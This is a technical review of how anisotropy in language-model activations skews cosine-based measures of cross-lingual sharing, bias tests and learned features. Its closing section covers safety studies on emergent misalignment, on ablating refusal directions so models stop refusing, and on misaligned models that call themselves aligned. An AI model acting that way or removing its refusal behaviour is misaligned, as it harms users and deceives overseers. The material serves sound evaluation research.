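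The gains averaged only about 0.35 points on scales of 0 to 100. The penalised models also had extra settings to tune, which gave them an advantage over the baseline. The evidence that forcing isotropy does harm is more convincing than the evidence that extra anisotropy helps. Rudman and Eickhoff acknowledge that fine-tuning leaves a model little time to adjust, so a model trained to be isotropic from the start might do better.

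One reason isotropy could hurt is that classification needs clusters. If a model places positive reviews in one tight group and negative reviews in another, variance is high along the direction between the groups. Equalising the variances spreads each group out until it is as wide as the gap between them. Ait-Saada and Nadif (2023) also connected isotropy with cluster structure, and Rudman and Eickhoff call isotropy and clustering incompatible. Their claim is reasonable for a task with two to five classes in a space of 768 dimensions, but it doesn't hold in general, since four tight clusters at the corners of a square have equal variance in both directions.

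None of this settles whether to correct vectors before comparing them. Forcing isotropy during training changes what the model learns, while whitening a saved copy of its activations doesn't change the model. A direction can be useful to a classifier and still dominate the cosine similarity between two inputs, hiding their other differences.

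## When correction changes the verdict: languages, bias tests and learned features

Correcting for anisotropy matters only if it changes what researchers conclude. Multilingual models provide the most detailed test. A model fine-tuned on a task in English can often do the same task in Turkish or Chinese, and the usual explanation is that it represents these languages in a partly shared way. Researchers have proposed several measures of this sharing, which often disagree. Holmström and colleagues compared four of them on the same 21 models and traced much of the disagreement to anisotropy.

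### Four measures of cross-lingual sharing

The study used 1,012 sentences, each available in ten languages, including English, Spanish, Arabic, Japanese and Turkish. The four measures work as follows:

- **CKA**, applied here within one model, compares the sentences in one language with their translations. The researchers averaged each sentence's vectors over its tokens, then averaged the scores over all language pairs and layers.
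- **Average neuron correlation (ANC)** takes one neuron at a time and correlates its activations on the sentences with its activations on their translations. The score is the average size of these correlations, ignoring their sign.
- **GMM dominance** reduces the token vectors to the principal components that hold 98% of the variance. It then fits one Gaussian, a bell-shaped cloud with its own centre and covariance, to each language. (GMM stands for Gaussian mixture model.) The score is the share of tokens that are more probable under another language's cloud than under their own.
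- **Interlingual local overlap (ILO)** finds each token's five nearest neighbours by cosine similarity, using all the coordinates, and checks which languages they come from.

ILO is the harmonic mean of a language's bridge score $B$ and reach score $R$, $2BR/(B+R)$, averaged over languages. The bridge score is the share of the language's tokens whose five neighbours include tokens from at least three other languages. The reach score is the share of the other languages that appear among the neighbours of at least one of its tokens.

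With 10,000 tokens per language, $R$ is almost certain to be close to 1, because a single token with a Turkish neighbour is enough to count Turkish as reached. ILO therefore depends almost entirely on $B$. An ILO of 0.40 means roughly a quarter of tokens have neighbours from three or more other languages. If neighbours came from the ten languages at random, about 93% of tokens would meet that threshold, and ILO would be 0.97.

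GMM dominance is the error rate of a classifier that uses the clouds to assign each token to its most probable language. With ten equally common languages, guessing would be wrong 90% of the time, so a score near 0.9 means that the components gave the classifier no useful information about language.

### The models and the transfer tasks

The 21 base models have between 125 million and 14 billion parameters. BLOOM, XGLM and Qwen3 are multilingual families with five sizes each. OPT, which also has five sizes, was trained mostly on English text and serves as a baseline. SmolLM3 is a single model with 3 billion parameters.

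To find out which measure is informative, Holmström and colleagues fine-tuned every model on English data for five tasks and tested it in up to nine other languages. The tasks were reading comprehension, judging whether one sentence follows from another, commonsense questions, topic classification, and finding the answer to a question in a passage. The transfer score is the average result over the five tasks. These are the results for six of the models:

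| Model | Components kept | GMM dominance | ILO | CKA | ANC | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-560M | 20 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 2 | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| OPT-6.7B | 3,477 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| XGLM-4.5B | 1,702 | 0.03 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3-8B | 2 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 2 | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.65 |

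The transfer scores are somewhat noisy. In the passage task, XGLM-1.7B scored only 0.38 even in English, while a model from the same family a third its size scored 0.72, so the larger model's fine-tuning probably went badly. According to the paper's main text, the researchers chose learning rates using validation accuracy, but according to the appendix, they used results in the target languages, which would make the transfer scores slightly too high.

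### Sharing in two dimensions

XGLM-4.5B, trained on 30 languages, transferred much better than OPT-6.7B, trained mostly on English, and its ILO was about three times as high. Yet GMM dominance is 0.03 for both models, which would mean that XGLM-4.5B shares no more between languages than OPT-6.7B does.

The difference comes from the 98% rule. It kept two components, the minimum the procedure allows, for every model with a GMM dominance above 0.75, and at least 20 for every other model. To see what the rule discarded, the researchers trained linear probes to identify the language from the kept components, the discarded remainder and the full vectors. In the middle layers of Qwen3, SmolLM3 and the larger BLOOM models, accuracy was close to chance (10%) on the kept components and 96–99% on the remainder.

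So the 0.90 for Qwen3-8B is what guessing would give. It shows that the two directions carry no information about language, not that the languages share representations. In XGLM-4.5B, the same rule kept 1,702 components, which did include information about language, and the classifier was almost never wrong. But it also had an unfair advantage there, because the researchers tested it on the same tokens they had fitted it to, and a covariance matrix for 1,702 components has about 1.4 million separate entries to estimate from 10,000 tokens.

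The evidence supports a weaker claim than Holmström and colleagues make when they describe language identity as "relocated" to the discarded directions. Probes on the full vectors identified the language correctly at least 96% of the time at every layer of every model, and removing two directions out of 4,096 could hardly have changed that. The two largest directions carry no linear information about language, which is more informative, but two random directions might not carry much either, and the study gives no figure for that comparison.

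The accuracy on full vectors also suggests that GMM dominance would be close to 0 for all 21 models if it used every coordinate. The score therefore depends mostly on how many components the rule keeps. The researchers say the split between the two groups of models does not depend on the 98% threshold. That is true for OPT and XGLM, which still keep at least 282 components at 90%, but BLOOM-560M drops from 20 to 2.

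This can also distort conclusions about training. After further training on instructions, BLOOM-560M's GMM dominance rose from 0.21 to 0.84, which would suggest that sharing had quadrupled, but its ILO rose only from 0.25 to 0.37. The number of components kept at the peak layer fell from 20 to 2, which probably explains most of the jump in GMM dominance.

### Which measures track transfer?

| Measure | Correlation with transfer | Controlling for model size | Without OPT | Tasks with a significant correlation | Within-family p-value |
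|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILO | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 5 of 5 | 0.014 |
| ANC | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 5 of 5 | 0.40 |
| GMM dominance | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 2 of 5 | 0.056 |
| CKA | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0 of 5 | 0.93 |

The last column gives the results of a test that controls for differences between model families. Qwen3 models might have both a high ILO and good transfer simply because they had more training data than OPT models. The researchers shuffled the transfer scores among models of the same family 10,000 times and counted how often the shuffled correlation was at least as high as the real one. Only ILO passed, and they recommend it as the main measure of sharing.

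However, the within-family test does not control for size. In BLOOM, OPT and Qwen3, larger models always have higher ILO and nearly always transfer better. XGLM is the only family where ILO does not follow size, because its largest model, XGLM-7.5B, has the lowest ILO (0.24) but the best transfer (0.60). Within XGLM, transfer has a rank correlation of −0.10 with ILO and, calculated from the published scores, 0.90 with parameter count. Parameter count would therefore do at least as well as ILO on the within-family test.

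Fine-tuning may explain the exception. It usually changed ILO only slightly, by a median of 0.021, but it raised XGLM-7.5B's ILO by 0.18 to 0.29 on every task. That would bring the model's ILO to 0.42 to 0.53, which fits its transfer score much better.

Comparing languages within one model avoids the problem of size. In 20 of the 21 models, languages with a higher ILO tended to have better transfer, with a median correlation of 0.68. ANC between each language and English also correlated positively with transfer in 20 models, with a median of 0.77. CKA with English had a median of 0.47, so it detects some sharing, although it is poor at comparing models. The amount of training data in each language could still account for part of these correlations, because a model trained on more Spanish may both represent it more like English and perform better in it.

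### Does the common offset inflate CKA or ILO?

CKA varied only between 0.58 and 0.73 across the 21 models. Holmström and colleagues attribute this to the narrow cone, saying that the shared direction inflates CKA. But a constant offset cannot inflate the linear CKA they used, because linear CKA centres the vectors first. They give centring as the reason the offset does not affect ANC.

Uneven variance is a more likely cause. CKA gives high-variance directions much more weight, while ANC puts every neuron on the same scale. With only 1,012 sentences and up to 5,120 neurons, chance agreement may also have narrowed the range by raising OPT's scores more than Qwen3's.

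ILO uses cosine similarity without centring, so an offset could affect it. To check, the researchers subtracted the mean over all tokens and languages and recomputed ILO. Its peak changed by 0.003 on average and by 0.010 at most.

This rules out the offset as a major influence, but not the high-variance directions, which centring leaves in place. If two directions with no information about language largely determined which tokens were neighbours, the languages would look mixed and ILO would be too high. In Qwen3-8B, ILO is 0.63, well below the 0.97 expected from random mixing, so those directions do not fully determine the neighbours, but they could still raise ILO. Removing the top two components and recomputing ILO would show by how much, but the study does not include this test.

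The offset mattered more when the researchers averaged each sentence's tokens before looking for neighbours. In that setting, centring changed ILO by 0.043 on average and by up to 0.127, with the largest changes in highly anisotropic models such as Qwen3-14B and SmolLM3. Sentence-level ILO still ranked the models almost the same way as token-level ILO, and its correlation with transfer was 0.93.

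These results come from only five model families, whose members share architecture and training data, and from ten languages that all have plenty of text online. They give no reason to think anisotropy prevents sharing. Qwen3 and SmolLM3 had the best transfer and were among the most anisotropic models by both measures. OPT-6.7B matched Qwen3-8B in mean random cosine but transferred poorly.

### One hundred concepts in 135 languages

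Subtracting a separate mean for each language can have a larger effect than subtracting one overall mean. *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation* (Mathewson, 2026) studied a 600-million-parameter version of NLLB-200, Meta's translation model for 200 languages, using words for 101 basic concepts, such as "night" and "water", in 135 languages.

Mathewson writes the vector for concept $c$ in language $\ell$ as a sum of four parts:

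$$e_{c,\ell}=\bar e+\mu_c+\lambda_\ell+\varepsilon_{c,\ell},$$

where $\bar e$ is the common offset, $\mu_c$ belongs to the concept, $\lambda_\ell$ belongs to the language, and $\varepsilon_{c,\ell}$ is the remainder. For isolated words, the concept accounted for 45% of the variance and the language for 26%. When Mathewson placed each word in the same English sentence, "I saw a … near the river", the language's share fell to 4%, because the shared context made the vectors more alike.

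To measure how well the model groups words by meaning, Mathewson divided the average cosine distance between different concepts by the average distance between translations of the same concept. A higher ratio means clearer grouping.

| Treatment | Isolated words | Words in an English sentence |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1.15 | 2.25 |
| Subtracting the overall mean | 1.76 | not given |
| Subtracting each language's mean | 2.46 | 2.69 |

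For isolated words, the ratio more than doubled, and Mathewson attributes the increase to removing differences between languages. But subtracting the overall mean had already raised the ratio to 1.76, so removing the language differences accounts for a further factor of 1.4. The ratio also rose from 1.15 to 2.60 among pairs of languages with different scripts, so the result does not depend on shared spelling.

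The raw vectors already grouped words by meaning, and centring made the grouping clearer. Mathewson describes the uncorrected ratio of 1.15 as only slightly above the 1.01 that results from shuffling the concept labels within each language, but 1.01 is the right baseline only for centred vectors. Without centring, the shuffled ratio would be close to 0, because each "concept" would be a mixture of 135 unrelated words and all the concept averages would lie close to the overall mean.

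Removing dominant components changed the similarity scores but hardly changed the ranking of concepts. For words in the English sentence, the average cosine between translations fell from 0.72 with no components removed to 0.59 with one, 0.58 with three and 0.56 with ten. The rankings of the 101 concepts correlated at 0.98 or above however many components Mathewson removed. With three removed, "night" had the highest similarity across languages (0.91) and "louse" the lowest (0.12).

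Anisotropy also affects comparisons between layers. Most of the apparent loss of sharing between languages in the last layer came from the vectors spreading out in general. In a subset of 39 languages, the average cosine between translations fell from 0.86 in the second-to-last layer to 0.80 in the last. But the distance between different concepts grew by 47%, about as much as the distance between translations (45%), and with each language's mean subtracted, the grouping ratio rose slightly, from 3.89 to 4.01. Some of the loss may be real, since translations of pronouns and verbs moved apart while those of concrete nouns such as "rain" and "dog" did not.

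### Random baselines above 0.90

Park and colleagues corrected their scores instead of their vectors. They studied questions that mix two languages, such as an English sentence with some Korean words, and measured whether each question's vector was closer to that of the fully English version or the fully translated one. The mean cosine between unrelated questions was 0.91 to 0.98 in the five Qwen models they tested and 0.79 to 0.89 in the other five.

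Their score is the cosine with the English version minus the cosine with the translation. The correction subtracts the random baseline $\mu$ from both cosines, which leaves their difference unchanged, and then divides by $1-\mu$. This multiplies the score by about 5 in Aya-Expanse-8B and by about 48 in Qwen3-30B-A3B, but it can't change the sign at any layer.

The main finding is about the sign, so it does not depend on the correction. In all ten models, questions with English grammar were closer to the English version on average, and questions with the other language's grammar were closer to the translation. Comparisons between models do depend on it. For questions with English grammar, the corrected score is 0.39 for Qwen3-30B-A3B and 0.30 for Aya-Expanse-8B. Multiplying by $1-\mu$ to undo the correction gives roughly 0.008 and 0.06, which reverses the order. (This is approximate because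 the baseline varies by layer.)

The corrected order is right if all vectors in a model are about the same distance from the mean, because dividing by $1-\mu$ then gives the same result as centring. Centring the vectors directly would avoid that assumption.

Park and colleagues also tested whether these positions affect the model's answers. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, they moved the vectors of the non-English words towards the average vector of the English words in the same question. The answer score rose from 6.81 to 8.75 out of 100. It also rose to 8.65 with the English average from an unrelated question, and to 8.18 with a random direction of matching length. Most of the gain therefore did not depend on where that particular question lay between the two languages.

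### Tests for social bias

Researchers often measure social bias in word vectors with the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). It uses two groups of target words, such as flowers and insects, and two groups of attribute words, such as pleasant and unpleasant words. Each target word's score is its average cosine similarity with the pleasant words minus its average cosine similarity with the unpleasant ones. The effect size is the difference between the two target groups' average scores, divided by the standard deviation of all the scores.

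Subtracting a random baseline could not change this effect size. The baseline cancels in each word's score, and dividing by $1-\mu$ scales the difference and the standard deviation equally. A distortion can therefore change the effect size only if it affects some words more than others.

*Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* whitened the vectors of seven models and ran ten standard tests on each, before and after. Of the 70 results, 12 were significant only before whitening, 10 were significant only after it, and 48 did not change status. Some examples:

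| Model | Target words | Attribute words | Effect before | Effect after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Instruments, weapons | Pleasant, unpleasant | −0.87 | 1.05 |
| GPT-2 | Mental, physical diseases | Temporary, permanent | −0.01 | 1.55 |
| GloVe | European-American, African-American names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 0.95 | 0.24 |
| word2vec | Male, female names | Career, family | 1.89 | 1.81 |
| RoBERTa, contrastively trained | Instruments, weapons | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.47 | 0.15 |

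Counting changes in significance gives only a rough idea of the effect of correction. If a p-value moves from 0.04 to 0.06, the result counts as having disappeared, while a large shift in effect size may not count at all. In GPT-2, the association of mathematics with male terms and arts with female terms went from −0.58 to 0.69, but neither value was significant, so this is one of the 48 unchanged results. Another seven results stayed significant although their effect size changed by more than 0.5.

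Eight of the 12 disappearances were in tests that compare European-American with African-American names. These results don't show that the models have no racial bias, because whitening can amplify directions that contain mostly noise as well as remove a distortion. There is also no independent measure of how strong the association in the vectors should be.

The tests with flowers, insects, instruments and weapons provide a partial check on the correction, because people reliably associate flowers and instruments with pleasant things. In BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, the expected association was missing from four of six results before whitening and became significant after it. This supports the correction, but whitening removed the same kind of association in the contrastively trained RoBERTa.

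Agreement with human ratings of word similarity is another check. Whitening raised the rank correlation with those ratings on one set of word pairs from 0.26 to 0.62 in GPT-2 and from 0.56 to 0.66 in BERT, so the corrected bias results for these models are more credible than the original ones. In word2vec, three of the ten bias tests changed status after whitening, but there is little reason to prefer the whitened results, because agreement with human ratings fell slightly on one set of pairs and rose slightly on another.

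The mean random cosine did not reliably predict how many results would change. RoBERTa had a mean of 0.95 and one changed result, while a contrastively trained BERT had a mean of 0.39 and four changed results. The whitening may also have fitted some models poorly, because for the transformer models the researchers estimated the mean and covariance from sentences, then applied them to vectors for individual words.

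### Stability of learned features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activation vectors by adding together a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers treat these directions as candidate concepts, but two autoencoders that start from different random weights often learn different dictionaries. Researchers therefore treat stability, the agreement between separate runs, as evidence that a direction reflects something in the model. They measure stability by matching the directions from two runs and averaging the cosine distances between the matched pairs.

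In 2025 Fel and colleagues proposed archetypal autoencoders, which build every dictionary direction as a weighted average of cluster centres from the data, and reported that these were more stable. *Ablating Archetypes* argues that a shared offset can inflate such stability results. The cluster centres in Pythia-160M resembled one another until centring removed the offset, so directions built from uncentred clusters can look alike even if the offset is all they share.

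The offset mattered much less than how the autoencoders started. Both archetypal runs began with the same cluster centres as their dictionaries, so the distance between them was zero before training. In the paper's own experiment, which used centred activations, it stayed at zero throughout. When each run started from different random weights instead, the distance after 50 million tokens was about 0.35 for archetypal autoencoders and 0.17 for ordinary ones. This showed that the method does not make separate runs converge. Centring corrected the measure but could not show this while the runs shared a starting point.

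### Reversed, resized or unchanged

Matching text with images is another case where correction changed the size of a score, since centring slightly raised the agreement that Bangachev and colleagues measured between models. With that case included, the conclusions divide as follows:

| Outcome | Conclusions |
|---|---|
| Reversed or lost | XGLM shares no more between languages than OPT; GPT-2 associates weapons with pleasant words more than instruments; 12 significant bias results; whether Aya-Expanse-8B or Qwen3-30B-A3B is drawn more strongly to English |
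| Changed in size | Average similarity of translations in NLLB-200 (lower); grouping by concept in NLLB-200 (clearer); similarity of cluster centres in Pythia-160M (almost gone); agreement between text and image models (slightly higher) |
| Survived | Ranking of concepts in NLLB-200; token-level ILO; effect of grammar on mixed-language questions; shared starting points as the cause of archetypal stability |

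Most of the reversals involved a step that reweights individual directions. GMM dominance discarded all but two directions in some models, and whitening gave every direction equal variance. Subtracting a single mean or baseline mostly changed the size of scores without changing their order within a model. The comparison between Aya-Expanse-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B is the exception, because each model has its own baseline.

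## Comparing refusal and misalignment directions in safety evaluations

Safety researchers often represent a behaviour, such as refusing a harmful request, as a single vector in activation space called a concept direction. They compare these vectors by cosine similarity. If the refusal directions from two sets of prompts have a high cosine similarity, the direction probably does not depend on the prompts' wording. If two misbehaving models have similar misalignment directions, they may share a cause that a single monitor could detect. Much of this work concerns emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on narrowly harmful data, such as insecure code, makes it misbehave on unrelated questions.

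### Subtracting two means

To find a refusal direction, researchers run a model on harmful and harmless requests, average the activation vectors of each set at one layer, and subtract:

$$r=\mu_{\text{harmful}}-\mu_{\text{harmless}}.$$

Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that weakening this direction makes a model stop refusing, while adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests. The same subtraction gives a misalignment direction when applied to a model's misaligned and aligned answers. Directions from different models are comparable only if the models' coordinates correspond, so researchers mostly compare models that share a base model.

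Subtracting one mean activation from another cancels their common offset but not the effect of unequal variances. Suppose one coordinate is always near 100, another tracks prompt length with a standard deviation of 10, and a third tracks harmfulness with a standard deviation of 1. If the harmful prompts average (100, 5, 1) and the harmless ones average (100, 1, −1), the difference is (0, 4, 2). Prompt length accounts for 80% of this direction's squared norm, although the two sets differ by only 0.4 standard deviations in prompt length and by 2 in harmfulness.

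If the model represents another behaviour in the fourth coordinate, and the prompts for that behaviour have the same imbalance in length, the two directions are (0, 4, 2, 0) and (0, 4, 0, 2). Their cosine is 16/20, or 0.8, although the behaviours have nothing in common.

Random imbalances have a similar effect. With $n$ inputs in each set, the sampling error in the difference has covariance $2\Sigma/n$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance within each set, so the error is largest along the high-variance directions. If $\delta$ is the true difference, two independent estimates of it have a cosine of about

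$$\frac{\|\delta\|^2}{\|\delta\|^2+2\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)/n},$$

where $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)$ is the total variance. Larger samples bring this closer to 1, but they do not remove a systematic imbalance.

### What cosine would chance give?

The spread of cosines between random inputs depends on the participation ratio, and the same holds for random concept directions. If two independent directions have mean zero and covariance $\Sigma$, with eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, their dot product has standard deviation $\sqrt{\sum\lambda_i^2}$, because each principal component adds an uncorrelated term with variance $\lambda_i^2$. Each vector has a typical length of $\sqrt{\sum\lambda_i}$, so

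$$\mathrm{sd}(\cos)\approx\frac{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}}{\sum_i\lambda_i}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\text{PR}}},$$

where PR is the participation ratio. The approximation is rough if one direction holds most of the variance, because the vectors' lengths then vary a lot.

The cosine between two random vectors has a standard deviation of 0.014 when 5,120 dimensions have equal variance, and 0.22 when the participation ratio is 20. A cosine of 0.4 is therefore 29 standard deviations from zero in the first case and 1.8 in the second. With 20 equal dimensions, about one random pair in 14 would have a cosine at least that far from zero.

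The choice of random vectors determines what the comparison tests. Vectors with equal variance in every direction give a chance level that is easy to exceed, because real activations rarely vary that evenly. Vectors with the activations' covariance $\Sigma$ account for dominant directions. Shuffling the labels of the two sets instead gives about the same chance level, because the difference between the means of two random groups has a covariance proportional to $\Sigma$. A stricter comparison uses directions for an unrelated contrast, such as formal versus casual writing, or directions from a model fine-tuned in the same way on harmless data.

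*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) measured whether the first training step on a dataset pushes Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct towards misaligned answers. The score was the cosine between that step and the change that would most strengthen the model's preference for such answers. Insecure code scored 0.019, while ordinary harmless chat scored 0.023. A random direction scored about 0.000003, so if that were the only baseline, the insecure code score would look like overwhelming evidence of a push towards misalignment.

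Nadaf also measured how the model's representations of a reckless speaker and a careful one differ in four domains, using four directions per domain. The directions from different domains overlapped by 0.513 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is 657 times the 0.00078 expected for random directions if variance were equal across all dimensions. If the differences effectively varied in only 20 dimensions, the chance overlap would be 4/20, or 0.2, and the ratio would be 2.6. Directions for writing style overlapped even more across domains, at 0.801. Nadaf therefore checked whether the speaker directions merely captured writing style, and found that about 82% of what they shared across domains lay outside the shared style directions.

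### Do emergently misaligned models share a direction?

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment by fine-tuning models on 6,000 examples of insecure code. Other researchers later produced it with harmful medical, financial and sports advice. In 2025 Soligo and colleagues reported that models trained on different datasets converge on nearly the same misalignment direction. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, give the cosines in that study as mostly above 0.8 and argue that the agreement does not extend to code. They computed misalignment directions for fine-tuned versions of Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct:

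| Model | Training data compared | Mean cosine | Range over layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical advice, financial advice | 0.77 | 0.73 to 0.82 |
| Olmo | Financial advice, insecure code | 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.37 |
| Olmo | Medical advice, insecure code | −0.04 | −0.10 to 0.02 |
| Qwen | Medical advice, odd tastes | 0.80 | 0.74 to 0.86 |
| Qwen | Medical advice, the same advice written as code | 0.46 | 0.36 to 0.63 |
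| Qwen | Medical advice, odd tastes written as code | −0.12 | −0.31 to −0.06 |

"Odd tastes" are unpopular aesthetic preferences, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos.

Li and colleagues report no correction for unequal variances and no chance level for these cosines, and mention neither for the earlier figure of 0.8. Centring would not change the cosines, since subtraction has already removed the offset. If the participation ratio were 20, a cosine of 0.8 would still be 3.6 standard deviations from zero, so chance probably doesn't explain the high values. The values of 0.18, −0.04 and −0.12 would all be within one standard deviation of zero, so the negative signs would mean little.

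Format seems to matter more than content here. The directions for bad medical advice and odd tastes have a cosine of 0.80, although the datasets have little in common except that both are conversations. The directions for the two medical datasets, which have the same content in different formats, have a cosine of 0.46. But a difference in format could lower the cosine even if both directions share a misalignment component. If both contained the same misalignment component of length 1, and the code-trained model's direction also had a code-versus-prose component of length 2, their cosine would be $1/\sqrt5$, or 0.45. Removing the code-versus-prose direction from both and recomputing the cosine would test this.

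Li and colleagues also tested the effect of removing misalignment directions from the activations of the Olmo model trained on bad medical advice. This model originally gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction lowered the rate to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction raised it to 15.3%. This is good evidence that the two directions are not interchangeable. The increase is harder to explain, because removing a direction nearly at right angles to the model's own should do little. The experiment did not include removing a random direction as a control, so the increase could be a side effect of disturbing that layer.

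Li and colleagues propose that similarity to the training data, rather than a common direction, explains which prompts misalignment spreads to. Across twelve fine-tuned models, prompts further from the average training prompt in the original model's activations drew less harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. This correlation is stronger than it would be for single prompts at a fixed layer, because they averaged the prompts in groups of up to 20 and chose the best layer for each model.

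The choice of distance also reversed one result. In Gemma-3-27B trained on insecure code, the prompt vectors' raw cosines with the training average were all between 0.95 and 0.99, but their lengths varied widely. Euclidean distance therefore mostly measured length, and prompts farther away by this measure drew more harmful answers. Cosine distance, which ignores length, gave the same negative relationship as in the other models.

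### Training method and better controls

The fine-tuning method may also affect a model's direction. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code. The model gave misaligned answers 3.4% of the time when they used LoRA, which trains a small low-rank addition to the weights, and 0.3% of the time when they trained all the weights. Li and colleagues trained all the weights of their insecure-code Olmo model, so its low cosines may not hold for LoRA models.

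Drake and Eberstadt also measured the cosine between the change in activations from fine-tuning and a misalignment direction. LoRA on insecure code gave cosines of 0.11 in the instruct model and 0.15 in the base model, while full fine-tuning gave an average of −0.07 in the instruct model. With a participation ratio of 20, none of these would be distinguishable from chance, but models trained on secure code provide a better comparison. LoRA on secure code gave about 0, so the positive shift seems specific to insecure code. The negative shift does not seem specific to insecure code, because full fine-tuning on secure code also gave about −0.07. The positive cosines may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers derived the direction from the same insecure-code LoRA models.

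In one comparison, Drake and Eberstadt used whitening to correct for unequal variances. This lowered the cosine between the base and instruct models' misalignment directions from 0.80 to about 0.31. They conclude that the two models share something, but less than the raw cosine suggests.

The lower figure, 0.31, may be the stronger evidence that the similarity isn't due to chance, because ideal whitening reduces the chance standard deviation with 5,120 dimensions to 0.014. But 0.31 could understate how much the models share, because whitening also amplifies sampling error in the many low-variance directions. Suppose the misaligned and aligned answers are three standard deviations apart and each set has 1,000 answers. The whitened difference then has a squared length of 9, and sampling error adds $2\times5{,}120/1{,}000$, or 10.24. Two independent estimates of the same direction would therefore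 have a whitened cosine of only 9/19.24, or 0.47. The whitened cosine between two halves of one model's data would show how high the score could go.

The case for convergence is stronger among models trained on advice. Nadaf compared how fine-tuning changed the activations of three LoRA models trained on medical, financial and sports advice. After Nadaf removed a component common to all three, the changes still had a similarity of 0.90. The usual chance level of 0.014 would have been too low a baseline, because removing one shared direction from three models leaves correlated remainders. Random adapters treated the same way scored 0.11.

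Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for the parts of the network that produce the misalignment direction. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on the same three kinds of advice. In each resulting model, they ranked 368 attention heads, which are units within a layer that pass information between tokens, by how much each head moved activations towards that model's misalignment direction. The same three heads were in the top five for all three models. Some of this agreement may come from the method, because the medical model wrote the answers used to compute all three directions.

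The behavioural test does not have that weakness. Replacing the outputs of each model's top five heads with those of the original model reduced misaligned answers from 38.9% to 22.9% for medical advice, from 50.7% to 12.5% for financial advice and from 41.7% to 11.1% for sports. Replacing the outputs of random heads from the same layers gave rates of 33.5%, 55.3% and 42.6%.

Nadaf explains that another figure in this debate, a cosine of 0.04, compares a mean-difference direction with the direction in which a one-dimensional adapter changes the activations. Because it does not compare two models' misalignment directions, it is not evidence that misaligned models fail to converge. If the activations had equal variance in every dimension, the cosine would be 2.9 standard deviations above zero, but with a participation ratio of 20 it would be only 0.2. The two directions may still be related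 in function, since the cosine between their downstream effects rose to 0.42 by layer 40, and removing the mean-difference direction from the adapter's change reduced misaligned answers from 17% to 13%.

Models also differ in how they describe themselves. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5 32B on six datasets and asked each model whether it more closely resembled an aligned or a misaligned AI. Models trained on medical, financial or sports advice chose the misaligned AI in 96–100% of trials. Those trained on insecure code, legal advice or security advice always chose the aligned AI, although many of their answers were harmful.

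This supports the view that emergent misalignment takes more than one form, but the split does not match the one Li and colleagues describe. Format alone cannot explain the split, because legal and security advice behaved like code here. Convergence is well supported for medical, financial and sports advice, but uncertain in other domains.

### Scoring refusal with a cosine

Developers release many fine-tuned versions of open models, and testing whether each still refuses harmful requests takes time. In *RAS*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose a faster check, the Refusal Alignment Score. They compute a refusal direction from the official instruct model, then average the cosine between that direction and a new version's activations on harmful prompts. The score gives equal weight to direct requests and requests in a jailbreak framing, such as role-play. They then use related models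 with known refusal rates to convert the drop from the official model's score into a value between 0 and 100.

The direction depended little on the prompts. In a Llama model, directions computed from five sets of 11 harmless and 11 harmful prompts had an average pairwise cosine of 0.939, with a minimum of 0.888. By the sampling formula, an average of 0.939 would mean sampling error adds only about 6% to the squared length of the true difference. This rules out chance as the source of the direction, but a feature that distinguishes harmful from harmless prompts in every set would give the same agreement. The direction could reflect recognition of harm as well as the decision to refuse, and Huang and colleagues do not claim to separate the two.

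The score can also change with the choice of prompts, even when the direction is stable. The original 11 harmful prompts had an average cosine of 0.283 with the direction, compared with 0.370 for a pool of 200 harmful prompts. This gap is about five times the standard deviation of the average across random sets of 11 prompts from that pool.

The offset, which had cancelled in the direction, returns in the score. If an activation is $\mu+x$, where $\mu$ is the offset and $x$ the input's own deviation, its cosine with a unit refusal direction $\hat r$ is

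$$\frac{\mu\cdot\hat r+x\cdot\hat r}{\|\mu+x\|}.$$

The offset can shift every score by changing the numerator and shrink every score by enlarging the denominator. The official Gemma and Qwen models complied with almost the same share of harmful requests, 23.0% and 23.6%, yet their scores on direct requests were 0.037 and 0.295. A large offset in Gemma would explain the difference, although other explanations are possible. Huang and colleagues avoid comparing raw scores between model families by calibrating each family separately.

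Calibration does not correct for an offset that changes during fine-tuning. If fine-tuning shifts all activations away from the refusal direction, the score falls even if harmful and harmless prompts remain as far apart as before. That fall might be appropriate, because a model that refuses above a fixed threshold would refuse less often. Reporting the gap between harmful and harmless prompts alongside the score would let readers distinguish a uniform shift from a loss of separation.

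On 18 models not used for calibration, the score correlated at 0.934 with the share of harmful requests that the models did not fulfil, and it ordered 83% of model pairs correctly. However, several of the 18 were versions whose makers had deliberately weakened the refusal-related representations, so lower scores for them were almost guaranteed. The score is less reliable for finer distinctions. In the Gemma family, the linear correlation was 0.994 but the rank correlation was only 0.771, which suggests that the score separated safe models from unsafe ones better than it ranked models within each group.

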